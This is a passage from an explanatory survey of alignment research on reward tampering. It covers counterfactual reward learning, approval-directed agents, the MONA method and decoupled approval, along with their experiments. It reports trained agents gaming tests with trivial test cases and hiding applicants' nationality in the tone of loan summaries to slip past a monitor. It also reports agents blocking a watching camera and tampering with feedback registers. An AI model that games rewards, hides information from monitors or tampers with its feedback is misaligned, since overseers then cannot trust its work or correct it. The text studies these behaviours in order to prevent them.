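The agent can learn how people answer neutral questions by watching them, without finding out what they privately want. Everitt and colleagues see this as the method's advantage over direct learning, provided that people's answers arise in the same way in the real and imagined cases. But the method treats whatever people would say under the safe policy as correct. If shy people hide that they want A when asked neutrally, the agent will act on their misleading answers.

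Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a small grid version of the career example, with money (worth 10 to a banker) above the agent and a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor) below. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The father stood one square away and the mother two squares away in the opposite direction. The safe policy was to go to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. A standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it reached first, and stayed undecided between the careers if it asked neither.

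| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money, for 9.5 | Takes the money at once, for 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money, expecting 4.9 but really getting −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once, for 0.9 |
| Each career equally likely from each parent | Asks the nearer father, expecting 5.2 but really getting 2.45 on average | Asks the mother, for 5.0 |

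In the first row, the standard agent knew what the mother would say, but it had to hear her say it before the answer counted. In the second row, it avoided asking because it knew that either parent would say "doctor".

The results depend on which safe policy the designers choose. If they had chosen a visit to the father, the counterfactual agent in the first row would have taken the stethoscope. A choice between parents is easy to see, but a safe policy for the budget assistant would have to specify how it talks to its user for months, and nobody knows which way of talking doesn't influence people's answers.

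The method can also make an agent ignore valid corrections. Suppose the assistant's safe policy is to do nothing except ask the user once a month what they want. The assistant instead starts paying bills early, and the user tells it to stop because the account keeps running out of money. Under the safe policy, the assistant would have paid no bills and the user would not have complained, so the assistant may ignore the complaint.

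Everitt and colleagues trace the counterfactual approach partly to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke on indifference. One way to make an agent indifferent to what it learns is to add compensating reward. In the A-or-B example, the designers could add 8 points whenever the agent hears "B" and does B. Either answer would then lead to a reward of 10, so even the learner that takes answers at face value would expect 10 from the neutral question and 9 from prompting. But if prompting didn't reduce the reward, this learner would have no reason to prefer the neutral question, because the compensation removes the gain from a false answer without making a true one more valuable.

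### Wanting information too much

An uninfluenceable learner can still have a strong motive to find out what people want. In the A-or-B example, an agent that doesn't ask will do A and expect a reward of 5. A truthful answer raises the expected reward to 6, so the agent should give up as much as 1 for that answer. If the stakes were a thousand times higher, it should give up as much as 1,000, and some ways of getting answers harm the person. Everitt and colleagues' example is an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. This isn't tampering in their sense, because the agent wants the truth.

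Designers can make the agent account for the burden of its questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a language-model assistant that estimates how much an answer would improve its work, subtracts the burden on the user of reading and answering the question, and asks only if the result is better than acting immediately. On a household planning task with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. A penalty per question accounts for nuisance, but designers would have to anticipate intimidation and penalize it separately.

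### Keeping a way to switch the learning off

Everitt and colleagues propose combining uninfluenceable learning with the TI-ignoring design, in which an agent plans as if its reward function will never change. The combined agent would expect its beliefs about the intended reward to change and plan for that. But it would ignore the possibility of someone replacing the learning process, so it would have no reason to prevent this. If the learning went wrong, the user could install a process that always returns the current reward function, which would turn the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring one.

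This would help the person in the block-building game, who could at least stop the robot from drawing further conclusions. But it doesn't give the agent a better model of prompted answers. It also depends on the user noticing that something is wrong, and an agent with a bad model may already have gained by telling the user that everything is fine.

### What researchers have built

Planning with these methods takes a lot of computation. A direct learner has to consider every belief it might come to hold, and a counterfactual agent has to predict an imaginary course of events as well as the real one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that their two-player game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that can't see part of the world's state. The game is therefore much easier to solve than the general problem of its type, but still hard. Everitt and colleagues ended their 2021 paper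 by calling for practical, scalable versions of their designs.

The cooperative game has since been developed furthest. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which house they wanted. There were more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and the reward, and searches ahead with those predictions. With a simulated partner, it cut the number of building actions the partner needed from about 200 to 158 and built 27% of the house. A carefully tuned version of a standard learning algorithm built 7.2%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

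The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. This is how an uninfluenceable learner should respond to feedback, but the setting avoids the hardest part of the problem. The training program knows each simulated partner's goal house, so it can compute the true reward, and researchers can study what people do when they have a known goal. Nobody can look up what the budget assistant's user really wants. The results also don't show how the assistant would behave if it could talk a player into asking for an easier house.

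REVOIR applies the cooperative game to language models, where such influence would be easier. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that trustworthy likelihoods may not be available for conversation, so their assistant has a language model propose things the user might want and score how well each fits the conversation. The simulated users answered according to their true intent, so the results are evidence that the assistant asks useful questions, but they don't show whether it would discount an answer it had led the user to give.

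The papers that introduced or formalised the other two designs contain only small demonstrations: the 20-state model for value reinforcement learning and the career grid for counterfactual reward functions. All of these methods treat what the person wants as fixed, so they don't apply when the agent's prompting changes what the person wants from B to A.

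## Does judging one action at a time remove the incentive?

Uninfluenceable learners infer a goal from what people say and plan far ahead to achieve it. Christiano's approval-directed agents don't need to know the person's goal, because they estimate only what the person would think of the next action. His *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay hosted on Arbital, a website of technical explanations, describes an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh should give higher ratings to actions that he expects to turn out better, so any concern for the future comes from his judgment, and Arthur doesn't plan to earn high ratings later.

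In the earlier three-step example, the budget assistant earned the highest total by lowering the user's expectations at the first step. An approval-directed assistant instead predicts how the user would rate a reply designed to lower their expectations. If the user would give it a 2 after thinking it through, the assistant replies honestly. It ignores the higher ratings that would follow, because those would be for later replies.

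In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski presents this as the counterpart of the observation-utility design, with the person judging plans instead of the reward function. The hard problem then starts to look like the easy one. Demski also sees two new problems. The agent relies on a learned model of the person's evaluation, and designers need some reason to trust that model. The agent also has to compete with systems that have the obvious advantage of planning ahead. Demski refers readers to Christiano's posts for answers, and the 2014 essay already contains some.

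### Trusting a model of the overseer

Hugh can't rate every action, so Arthur relies on predicted ratings, and some will be wrong. Christiano expects these errors to do less harm than errors in a goal. Suppose Hugh is apathetic and only glances at the actions he rates. An agent with a badly specified goal would pursue it and have a reason to conceal the problem, but Arthur would merely work carelessly. Hugh would soon notice, unless he had approved of actions that hid the mistake.

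Arbital's *Act based agents* extends this argument to a wider class, which Christiano calls act-based agents. They serve the user's short-term wishes about what to do next instead of a long-term goal. He thinks a wide range of starting behaviour is good enough, because an agent that starts within it will ask questions and improve. Even a vague model of people predicts that they don't want an AI to kill or manipulate them and would like it to ask when it is unsure. The argument is weaker for flattery, since many people approve of it at the time.

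Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh rates actions. Christiano imagines that Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a detour and −100 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour.

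Learning approval from examples is harder. In Christiano's sketch, Hugh can enter a rating for any past action whenever he likes, and Arthur picks the action that he expects to receive the highest rating if Hugh ever enters one. Christiano says that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate these ratings, but he wouldn't use the design where the stakes are high. One difficulty is timing. If Arthur's prediction takes into account what an action will do to Hugh before Hugh rates it, an action that wins him over afterwards will score well. (Decoupled approval deals with this by drawing the judged action independently of the action taken.)

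If Arthur makes his predictions by aiming for accuracy, he still has a goal. Christiano suggests making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that he performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of it. Such an agent wouldn't search for actions that Hugh rates too highly by mistake, since Hugh wouldn't approve of the search. Christiano thinks the most important open question is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way. He warns that agents selected only for earning high approval in tests may not seek approval elsewhere.

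### Competing with agents that plan ahead

Arthur chooses an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits how good his decisions can be. At chess, he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when other moves are better.

Christiano has several replies. Hugh's rating is hypothetical, so the Hugh whom Arthur consults can think for much longer than the real Hugh has time to. Hugh can also rate smaller decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should explore next. If he thinks carefully about each of billions of such decisions, the whole system could become much smarter than he is. Finally, Hugh can use computers and assistants, and Arthur can help oversee a more capable successor.

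Act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, which Christiano considers both their main drawback and the reason they are robust. He thinks users need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems, though a person could take a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in a few seconds. He intends the arrangement to last at most until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was when he wrote.

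These replies show how the overseer could improve, but they don't show that the overseer would keep up. Christiano says he is "cautiously optimistic" that approval-directed agents can be about as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer.

### What short-sightedness removes

Myopic optimization trains each action only on its own immediate score. It removes some of the budget assistant's reasons to influence the user and leaves others in place:

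- **Removed:** this reply → user's standards → ratings of later replies
- **Left in place:** this reply → user's beliefs about this reply → rating of this reply

If each reply gets credit only for its own rating, the assistant gains nothing from months of praise that make the user easier to satisfy. But it still gains by not mentioning the overdrawn account if that raises the rating of the same reply. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the models misled people within single answers, so judging one answer at a time wouldn't have removed the incentive.

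The incentive also remains when the overseer considers a reply's long-term effects. The overseer can still be wrong about them, and the assistant gains by making the reply look more useful than it is.

### Training with short sight and far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the discounted rewards that follow. MONA drops the later rewards and chooses action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximize

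$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The training program splits each attempt into single steps, adds $r^A$ to each step's immediate reward, and updates the network as usual.

Farquhar and colleagues apply the path rule for causal influence diagrams to the ordinary and MONA objectives. The ordinary agent can gain by controlling every later state and reward, while the MONA agent can gain only by controlling the state its action directly affects, the immediate reward and the approval. The researchers point out that the MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for instance by making a rater think an action will lead to good results.

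MONA therefore targets what the paper calls multi-step reward hacking, in which getting the undesired reward takes at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues built three settings where such a strategy earns reward. The first two were two-step tasks, with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. The third was a small grid game.

| Setting | Task | What ordinary reinforcement learning taught | What MONA taught |
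|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write ten tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Repeat one trivial test, then write code that passes only that | Write more varied tests and better code |
| Loan applications | Summarize an application, then accept or reject it from the summary alone | Hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary | Decide without using nationality |
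| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with a box, then push both boxes in | Push in one box |

In the programming setting, another language model scored the agent's tests for validity and correctness but not coverage. The reward for the agent's code was the share of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent answered a sorting problem with ten copies of the same test, which used an already sorted list, and code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent earned more observed reward, but the MONA agent did better on held-out tests.

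In the loan setting, the researchers built data in which nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. The ordinary agent scored far above 0.4, and the monitor rarely penalized it. The agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, and it used the tone to decide. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its reward fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference.

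In the grid game, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. The agent blocked the camera with longer horizons but not with a horizon of one step. They also started one version from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained this behaviour away. The method therefore keeps an agent from discovering a bad strategy and also stops rewarding one it already has.

### How much of the credit belongs to the rater

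Both agents in each comparison received the same step-by-step rewards, so the difference comes from how training used them. But the results also depended on what the raters favoured. Filan (2025), in an interview with co-author David Lindner, asks why a myopic agent wouldn't write trivial tests too, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner thinks the main reason is that the scoring model was told to judge correctness but probably also favoured more thorough tests. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner would expect a trivial test to score about as well as a good one in that version, with only the agent's initial habits favouring the good one.

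In one run of the loan experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the pattern of results stayed the same. They suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. So the experiment shows that removing later reward prevented the coordinated trick, but not that the monitor's approval led the agent to write fair summaries.

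The programming agent also found a single-step trick, sometimes writing code that listed the expected answer to each test. The length penalty kept this from increasing the agent's reward, but that penalty is an ordinary patch of the kind MONA is meant to make less necessary. Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step tricks are easier to find and fix, and that designers should make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately.

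### When approval brings the trick back

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by replacing the loan monitor's approval with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, and the copy unknowingly used it. Myopia removed the agent's reason to cooperate with its later self, but not with the copy.

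Predictions can cause the same problem if the predictor is good enough. In the paper's example, an overseer asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high score without anyone telling the overseer why.

In the interview, Filan raises the researcher Richard Ngo's related objection that an overseer who imagines the future can be fooled by what they imagine. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines liking the finished book without noticing that it will be propaganda for AI. The overseer's approval then rewards the first step of a long manipulation. Filan and Lindner agree that this would happen when the overseer foresees that the result will look good but not that the way the AI gets there is bad. If the overseer doesn't foresee that a strange action will lead to a good-looking result,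 they won't reward it, and if they foresee both the result and how it comes about, they will disapprove.

Lindner considers this middle case unlikely for a person thinking things through. Filan suggests it could happen when an AI proposes to set up a company or program to pursue some target, and the overseer can tell that the target will be met but not how. Lindner accepts that approval in such cases brings the outcome into the reward, and says they have no general answer for how to design the approval signal.

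### What the safety costs

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action equals the value an expert would get by taking over after it, MONA does at least as well as the expert. The agent can improve on the expert by choosing a better action at each step. With ideal foresight, it would find the best possible policy. But the agent normally earns less observed reward than it would under ordinary reinforcement learning, and it gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

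Their example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which baffled top players. MONA would probably not have found it. Filan, who follows the game closely, partly disagrees, because strong players took the move seriously once they had seen it. He proposes training a Go program on the judgments of a strong amateur to measure how much better than its overseer it could become. Lindner thinks it could become much better, because judging an idea is easier than inventing one. He often recognizes that a student's research idea is excellent even though he wouldn't have had it himself.

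Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write in *MONA*, the blog post about the paper, that the method has no guarantees. Each step towards a harmful result might look best to the overseer. An agent might also have its own goals, reason about its future selves and choose an action that commits them to those goals, even though its training doesn't reward this. The paper doesn't recommend MONA for current systems, whose developers can still detect and patch most bad behaviour. It suggests exceptions where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitors.

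*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, is the closest thing to a replication. Heath analyzed the original team's released data rather than rerunning the full experiment. He confirmed that ordinary reinforcement learning ended up blocking the camera and scoring twice in 91.5% of cases, and that MONA never did. He then replaced the perfect approval signal with one from simple classifiers trained on examples.

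| Approval | Exploited the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Perfect | 0% | 99.9% |
| Best learned version | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned version trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations ran only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. His result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The experiment does show that the method still lacks an approval model good enough to teach the task, which is the problem Demski raised in his first objection.

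### Approval without an overseer who understands the work

Christiano planned to build such agents with iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which trains each new system on what a person can do with help from copies of the previous one. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes says he has never believed that IDA would work well. But he thinks approval-direction might still be viable without it, because people sometimes act in an approval-directed way.

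Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who is proud of being honest because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so it loses its appeal even if it would certainly fool the real Hugh. Byrnes attributes this to a hypothetical part of the brain's reward system that he calls Approval Reward, and he suggests that something like it might work in an AI built on similar principles.

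He concedes that other motives can outweigh the influence of the imagined Hugh, and that Alex responds to what he believes Hugh values, a belief that may be wrong. The post offers no plan for building such an AI. It also restates Demski's second objection as an *alignment tax*, a loss of capability that a safety method imposes. If an AI is inventing advanced nanotechnology, an internal copy of today's overseer can't judge its ideas, because the overseer doesn't understand the terms.

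A commenter asks whether people are limited in the same way, suggesting that perhaps the most brilliant people go into mathematics instead of philosophy or long-term strategy because others can check mathematics more easily. If so, the human example doesn't show that the problem can be solved. Byrnes replies that his point is narrower. A physicist can take pride in having the character of someone they admire, even someone dead or fictional who could never have evaluated string theory, because the admired figure would be judging the physicist's honesty, not the physics.

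This would avoid much of the tax, but the commenter points out that nothing would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. The commenter also suggests that people with such motives may do good partly because their intelligence is limited, and that somebody would copy an AI design and remove the limit. Another commenter proposes rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated person understands, and having that person reject plans that rest on concepts they can't follow. That would make the overseer safer to rely on, but it would bring back the tax for ideas that are too hard to explain.

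### What the overseer can't see

Suppose the budget assistant proposes combining the household's debts into one loan with a lower monthly payment. The contract allows the lender to double the interest rate in the third year, but the user doesn't understand that clause and would approve the loan however long they thought about it. An approval-directed assistant that correctly predicts this will propose the loan, and MONA will reward the proposal. Myopia means the assistant gains nothing by spending months preparing the user to accept the loan, but it doesn't help the user understand the clause. An assistant with Alex's pride in honesty would mention the clause, but only if the assistant itself understood it.

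Assisted evaluation is meant to help the overseer see such things. In amplification, the overseer has copies of the AI work through parts of the question, such as each clause of the contract. In debate, two AI systems argue for and against the action, so one of them gains by pointing out the clause. Farquhar and colleagues think all such methods proposed so far work only up to a point, and they want MONA to limit agents to strategies the overseer can still judge.

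## What does decoupled approval guarantee, and where does it fail?

A well-informed overseer is harder to fool about a loan contract, but the assistant can still gain by influencing the rating. Myopic training credits each reply with the rating that follows it, so a reply that corrupts the rating earns the corrupted rating. Decoupled approval breaks this link. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, asks the evaluator about the other, and learns only from the answer. The method's guarantee holds for one kind of corruption, and an earlier result explains why it needs some restriction.

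### Why no learner can cope with every kind of corruption

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each state $s$ a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

In an example similar to the rigged chess sensor, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so $C_s$ returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. The notation also covers bugs and deceived supervisors, since it describes only how the observed reward differs from the true one.

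If the corruption function could be anything, no learning method does well in every possible world. The proof pairs each world with another where every true reward $r$ is instead $1 - r$ and the corruption function makes the observed rewards the same. For example, suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. Those rewards could be accurate, or the true rewards could be 0 in the shower and 1 for baking. The robot observes the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. If it earns 90 over 100 steps in one world, it earns 10 in the other.

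Everitt and colleagues measure the damage by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew which world it was in. A learner's worst-case regret is its regret in the world that suits it least, and for any learner this is at least half the highest worst-case regret possible.

Designers usually know more than this, and might know that only a few states are corrupt. Even then, an agent that treats its reward as evidence about the true reward, as uninfluenceable learners do, can do as badly as an ordinary reward maximizer. The 2017 paper shows this with problems in which at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are common and the agent can reach any state. After exploring, the agent chooses the observed reward that it considers the best sign of a high true reward and goes to the state where it saw that value, which may be corrupt. With 100 states that might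 be corrupt, the long-run loss can reach 0.99 per step, out of a possible 1.

### Asking about somewhere else

Both agents fail because they can learn a state's reward only while in that state. They therefore never get evidence against a corrupt state that reports a high reward for itself, which the paper calls "self-aggrandising". To address this, Everitt and colleagues consider *decoupled* feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive a report about another state's reward.

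Suppose a robot knows that its reports are unreliable in at most one of two rooms, and that each room's true reward is 0 or 1.

| What the robot can hear about | Reports in the kitchen | Reports in the bathroom | Possible true rewards (kitchen, bathroom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the room it is in | Kitchen 0 | Bathroom 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both rooms | Kitchen 0, bathroom 1 | Kitchen 0, bathroom 1 | (0, 1) |

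In the second row, the reports could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt, which the robot knows is false. More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by hearing about it from one state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states (seven are enough when $q = 3$), because most of those reports must be right.

Some ways of learning from people meet this condition more easily than others. A robot in the laboratory can ask its supervisor about the shower, and a robot almost anywhere can read stories about any state. The cooperative game between a person and a robot does less well, because the robot sees only what the person does in the current state. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the robot misperceives the person's actions in one room. All its evidence about which room the person prefers comes from inside that room, so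 it stays there, wrongly concluding that the person wants to be there. This example is more contrived than the one for ordinary reinforcement learning, so they infer that such robots may be less vulnerable.

For agents that can't get reports from elsewhere, the paper proposes quantilization, which here means choosing at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold. If high rewards are common and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, such an agent loses at most about 0.06 per step in the long run.

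The majority argument assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it hears a report, not on what the report is about. Everitt and colleagues think this assumption suits faulty sensors, but that mistakes by human evaluators probably need a different analysis. A supervisor who is wrong about showers will give the same wrong answer in every room, so the majority vote will be wrong too.

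### Adding the evaluator's answers

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, extend the problem to feedback of any kind. In their *corrupt feedback* decision problem, each step goes as follows:

1. In state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and sends the evaluator a query $k$.
2. The evaluator's feedback is $d = \delta(s, k)$.
3. The world moves to a new state $s'$, which depends on $a$.
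4. The agent receives $\tilde{d} = c(s', k, d)$, where $c$ is the corruption function.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the query is always the action just taken and the feedback is its reward. The corruption function can depend on the query. It can also depend on the new state, so an action can affect the feedback that arrives immediately after it.

Much the same team uses this framework in its work on decoupled approval. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, take the feedback to be approval, meaning the evaluator's judgment of how good the queried action would be, with its consequences included. The agent can therefore optimize myopically. They then restrict the corruption to a single form:

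$$c(s, k, d) = d + c_s$$

The state adds the same number $c_s$ to the feedback for every query, which the paper calls *additive query-independent* corruption. For example, a button might raise the agent's score by a fixed amount. The corruption can be arbitrarily large, and the agent's actions can cause it, but it can't raise one answer's score more than another's.

Uesato and colleagues imagine a person who rates each proposed action before the agent carries it out. A proposal to tamper gets an honest rating because the tampering hasn't happened yet. This is impractical because the agent has to wait for every rating. Drawing the query independently of the action taken has a similar effect and lets the evaluator answer later.

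### How the corruption cancels out

The policy-gradient version needs one change to an ordinary training program. In state $s$, the program draws an action $a$ and a query $k$ separately from the same policy $\pi_\theta$. The agent carries out $a$, receives the possibly corrupt approval $\tilde{d}$ of $k$, and the program adjusts the weights $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde{d}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

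The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make $k$ more probable, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. High approval therefore makes the queried action more probable, not the action the agent took. If $k$ always equaled $a$, this would be ordinary policy-gradient training on approval.

The proof works out the average adjustment. Under the assumption about corruption, $\tilde{d} = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$, so the average splits into two parts:

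$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde{d}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The second part is a product of two averages because $c_{s'}$ depends on the action taken, and the program drew the query independently of that action. The last average is zero:

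$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \sum_k \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all the queries always add up to 1, so no change of weights can raise all of them. With decoupled approval, the corruption term averages to zero however large it is, leaving the average update that honest approval would have produced. In ordinary approval training, the query is the action, so the corruption is high exactly when the update makes tampering more probable, and the average no longer splits into a query factor and a corruption factor.

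Suppose the budget assistant can work, which the evaluator scores 1, or tamper, which the evaluator scores 0. Tampering adds 10 to the feedback that follows. Ordinary approval training compares a 1 for working with a 10 for tampering, so it favours tampering. Under decoupled approval, an assistant that tampers 20% of the time receives an average of 1 + 2 = 3 for queries about working and 0 + 2 = 2 for queries about tampering. At 90%, the averages are 10 and 9. Working averages 1 more than tampering however often the assistant tampers.

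The table works through one update for an assistant that tampers 20% of the time and has a single weight controlling its probability of working. The push is the change in that weight per point of approval.

| Action taken | Query | Probability | Approval received | Push towards working, per point | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 0.64 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.128 |
| Work | Tamper | 0.16 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
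| Tamper | Work | 0.16 | 11 | +0.2 | +0.352 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0.04 | 10 | −0.8 | −0.320 |

The contributions add up to +0.16, the same as with honest approval. Ordinary approval training would give 0.16 − 1.6 = −1.44, a strong push towards tampering. The two rows in which the assistant tampers nearly cancel, but either one alone changes the weight a lot. The guarantee therefore applies to the average of many updates, and corruption makes training noisier.

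Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update never lowers true approval for a policy that mixes two fixed strategies. They can't prove that a neural network will reach the best policy, because no such proof exists even for ordinary training.

The evaluator in this example gives tampering a 0 because no work gets done, so it doesn't need to know what tampering is. This is an advantage over methods that must recognize and punish every trick, but it also limits what decoupled approval achieves. If a reply did the household's accounts and tampered as well, an evaluator who hadn't noticed the tampering would give it a 1, the same as honest work. The assistant would then have no incentive either to tamper or to avoid tampering.

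### Why the Q-learning version needs a correction

In the Q-learning version, the agent keeps an estimate of the approval for each action and moves the estimate towards the answer whenever it asks about that action. Independent draws are not enough here, because the agent's policy changes during training and determines both how often the agent tampers and how often it asks about tampering.

Suppose the assistant tampers 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% of the time in the second, and in each half asks about tampering as often as it tampers. Tampering adds an average of 9 to the feedback in the first half and 1 in the second. Nine out of ten queries about tampering fall in the first half, so their average feedback is 0 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. Nine out of ten queries about working fall in the second half, so their average feedback is 1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8. Working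 gets 1 more than tampering on average within each half, but tampering gets 5.4 more over the whole of training.

The correction is to divide each update by the probability that the agent sends that query, so rarer queries get larger updates. The two phases then count equally in both estimates, which are 6 for working and 5 for tampering. Uesato and colleagues prove that with this correction the differences between the estimates converge to the differences in true approval.

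The experiments tested this on the problem with approvals of 1 and 0 and a bonus of 10, running each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates.

| Algorithm | Runs that favoured working on more than 80% of steps |
|---|---|
| Decoupled Q-learning | 98% |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 15% |
| Ordinary approval Q-learning | 0% |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 95% |
| Ordinary approval policy gradient | 0% |

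Another test used 1,000 random problems with ten states and four actions each, in which corruption was larger than reward. The decoupled policy gradient earned more than 80% of what the evaluator's own policy earned in every problem. Ordinary approval training did so in 35% of them.

In the uncorrected version, the agent learns to tamper even though no query causally affects the corruption, because its policy influences both the queries and the corruption. Inferring incentives from a diagram can therefore be misleading.

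### When tampering raises only its own score

If tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering, the corruption depends on the query, which breaks the assumption Uesato and colleagues make. They call this kind of action *self-aggrandizing*.

Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant tampers. A query about working still receives a 1. A query about tampering receives 10 when the assistant has just tampered and 0 otherwise, an average of $10p$. Decoupled training therefore favours tampering as soon as $10p$ exceeds 1, that is, once $p$ is above 0.1. With the single weight from the table, the average push towards working is

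$$p\,(1-p)\,(1 - 10p)$$

At $p = 0.05$, this is about +0.024, and training makes tampering rarer. At $p = 0.2$, it is −0.16, and each update makes tampering more probable. That raises the average answer about tampering and so strengthens the next update. Ordinary approval training compares 1 for not tampering with 10 for tampering at any value of $p$, so decoupling still helps, but only if the assistant starts with $p$ below a threshold. The threshold is the gap in true approval divided by the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 100, it falls to 1%.

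Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that a weaker guarantee would hold if the agent seldom chose self-aggrandizing actions, but they leave the proof to future work. The safety case therefore depends partly on the starting policy. A model that already tampers occasionally, perhaps because it has read about tampering, may do so too often for that guarantee to hold even before training begins.

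### Tests with movable feedback

REALab is a simulated 3D environment built to study how neural network agents tamper with their feedback. Every number that passes between the designers and the agent is stored in a *register*, an object made of two blocks. The distance between the blocks encodes the number, so an agent that pushes or throws them changes the number it will read. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every reading after it.

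In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent sees a large room from a first-person view and collects apples. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Picking up the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the number written. The return is the true reward from apples.

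| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward that the agent can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
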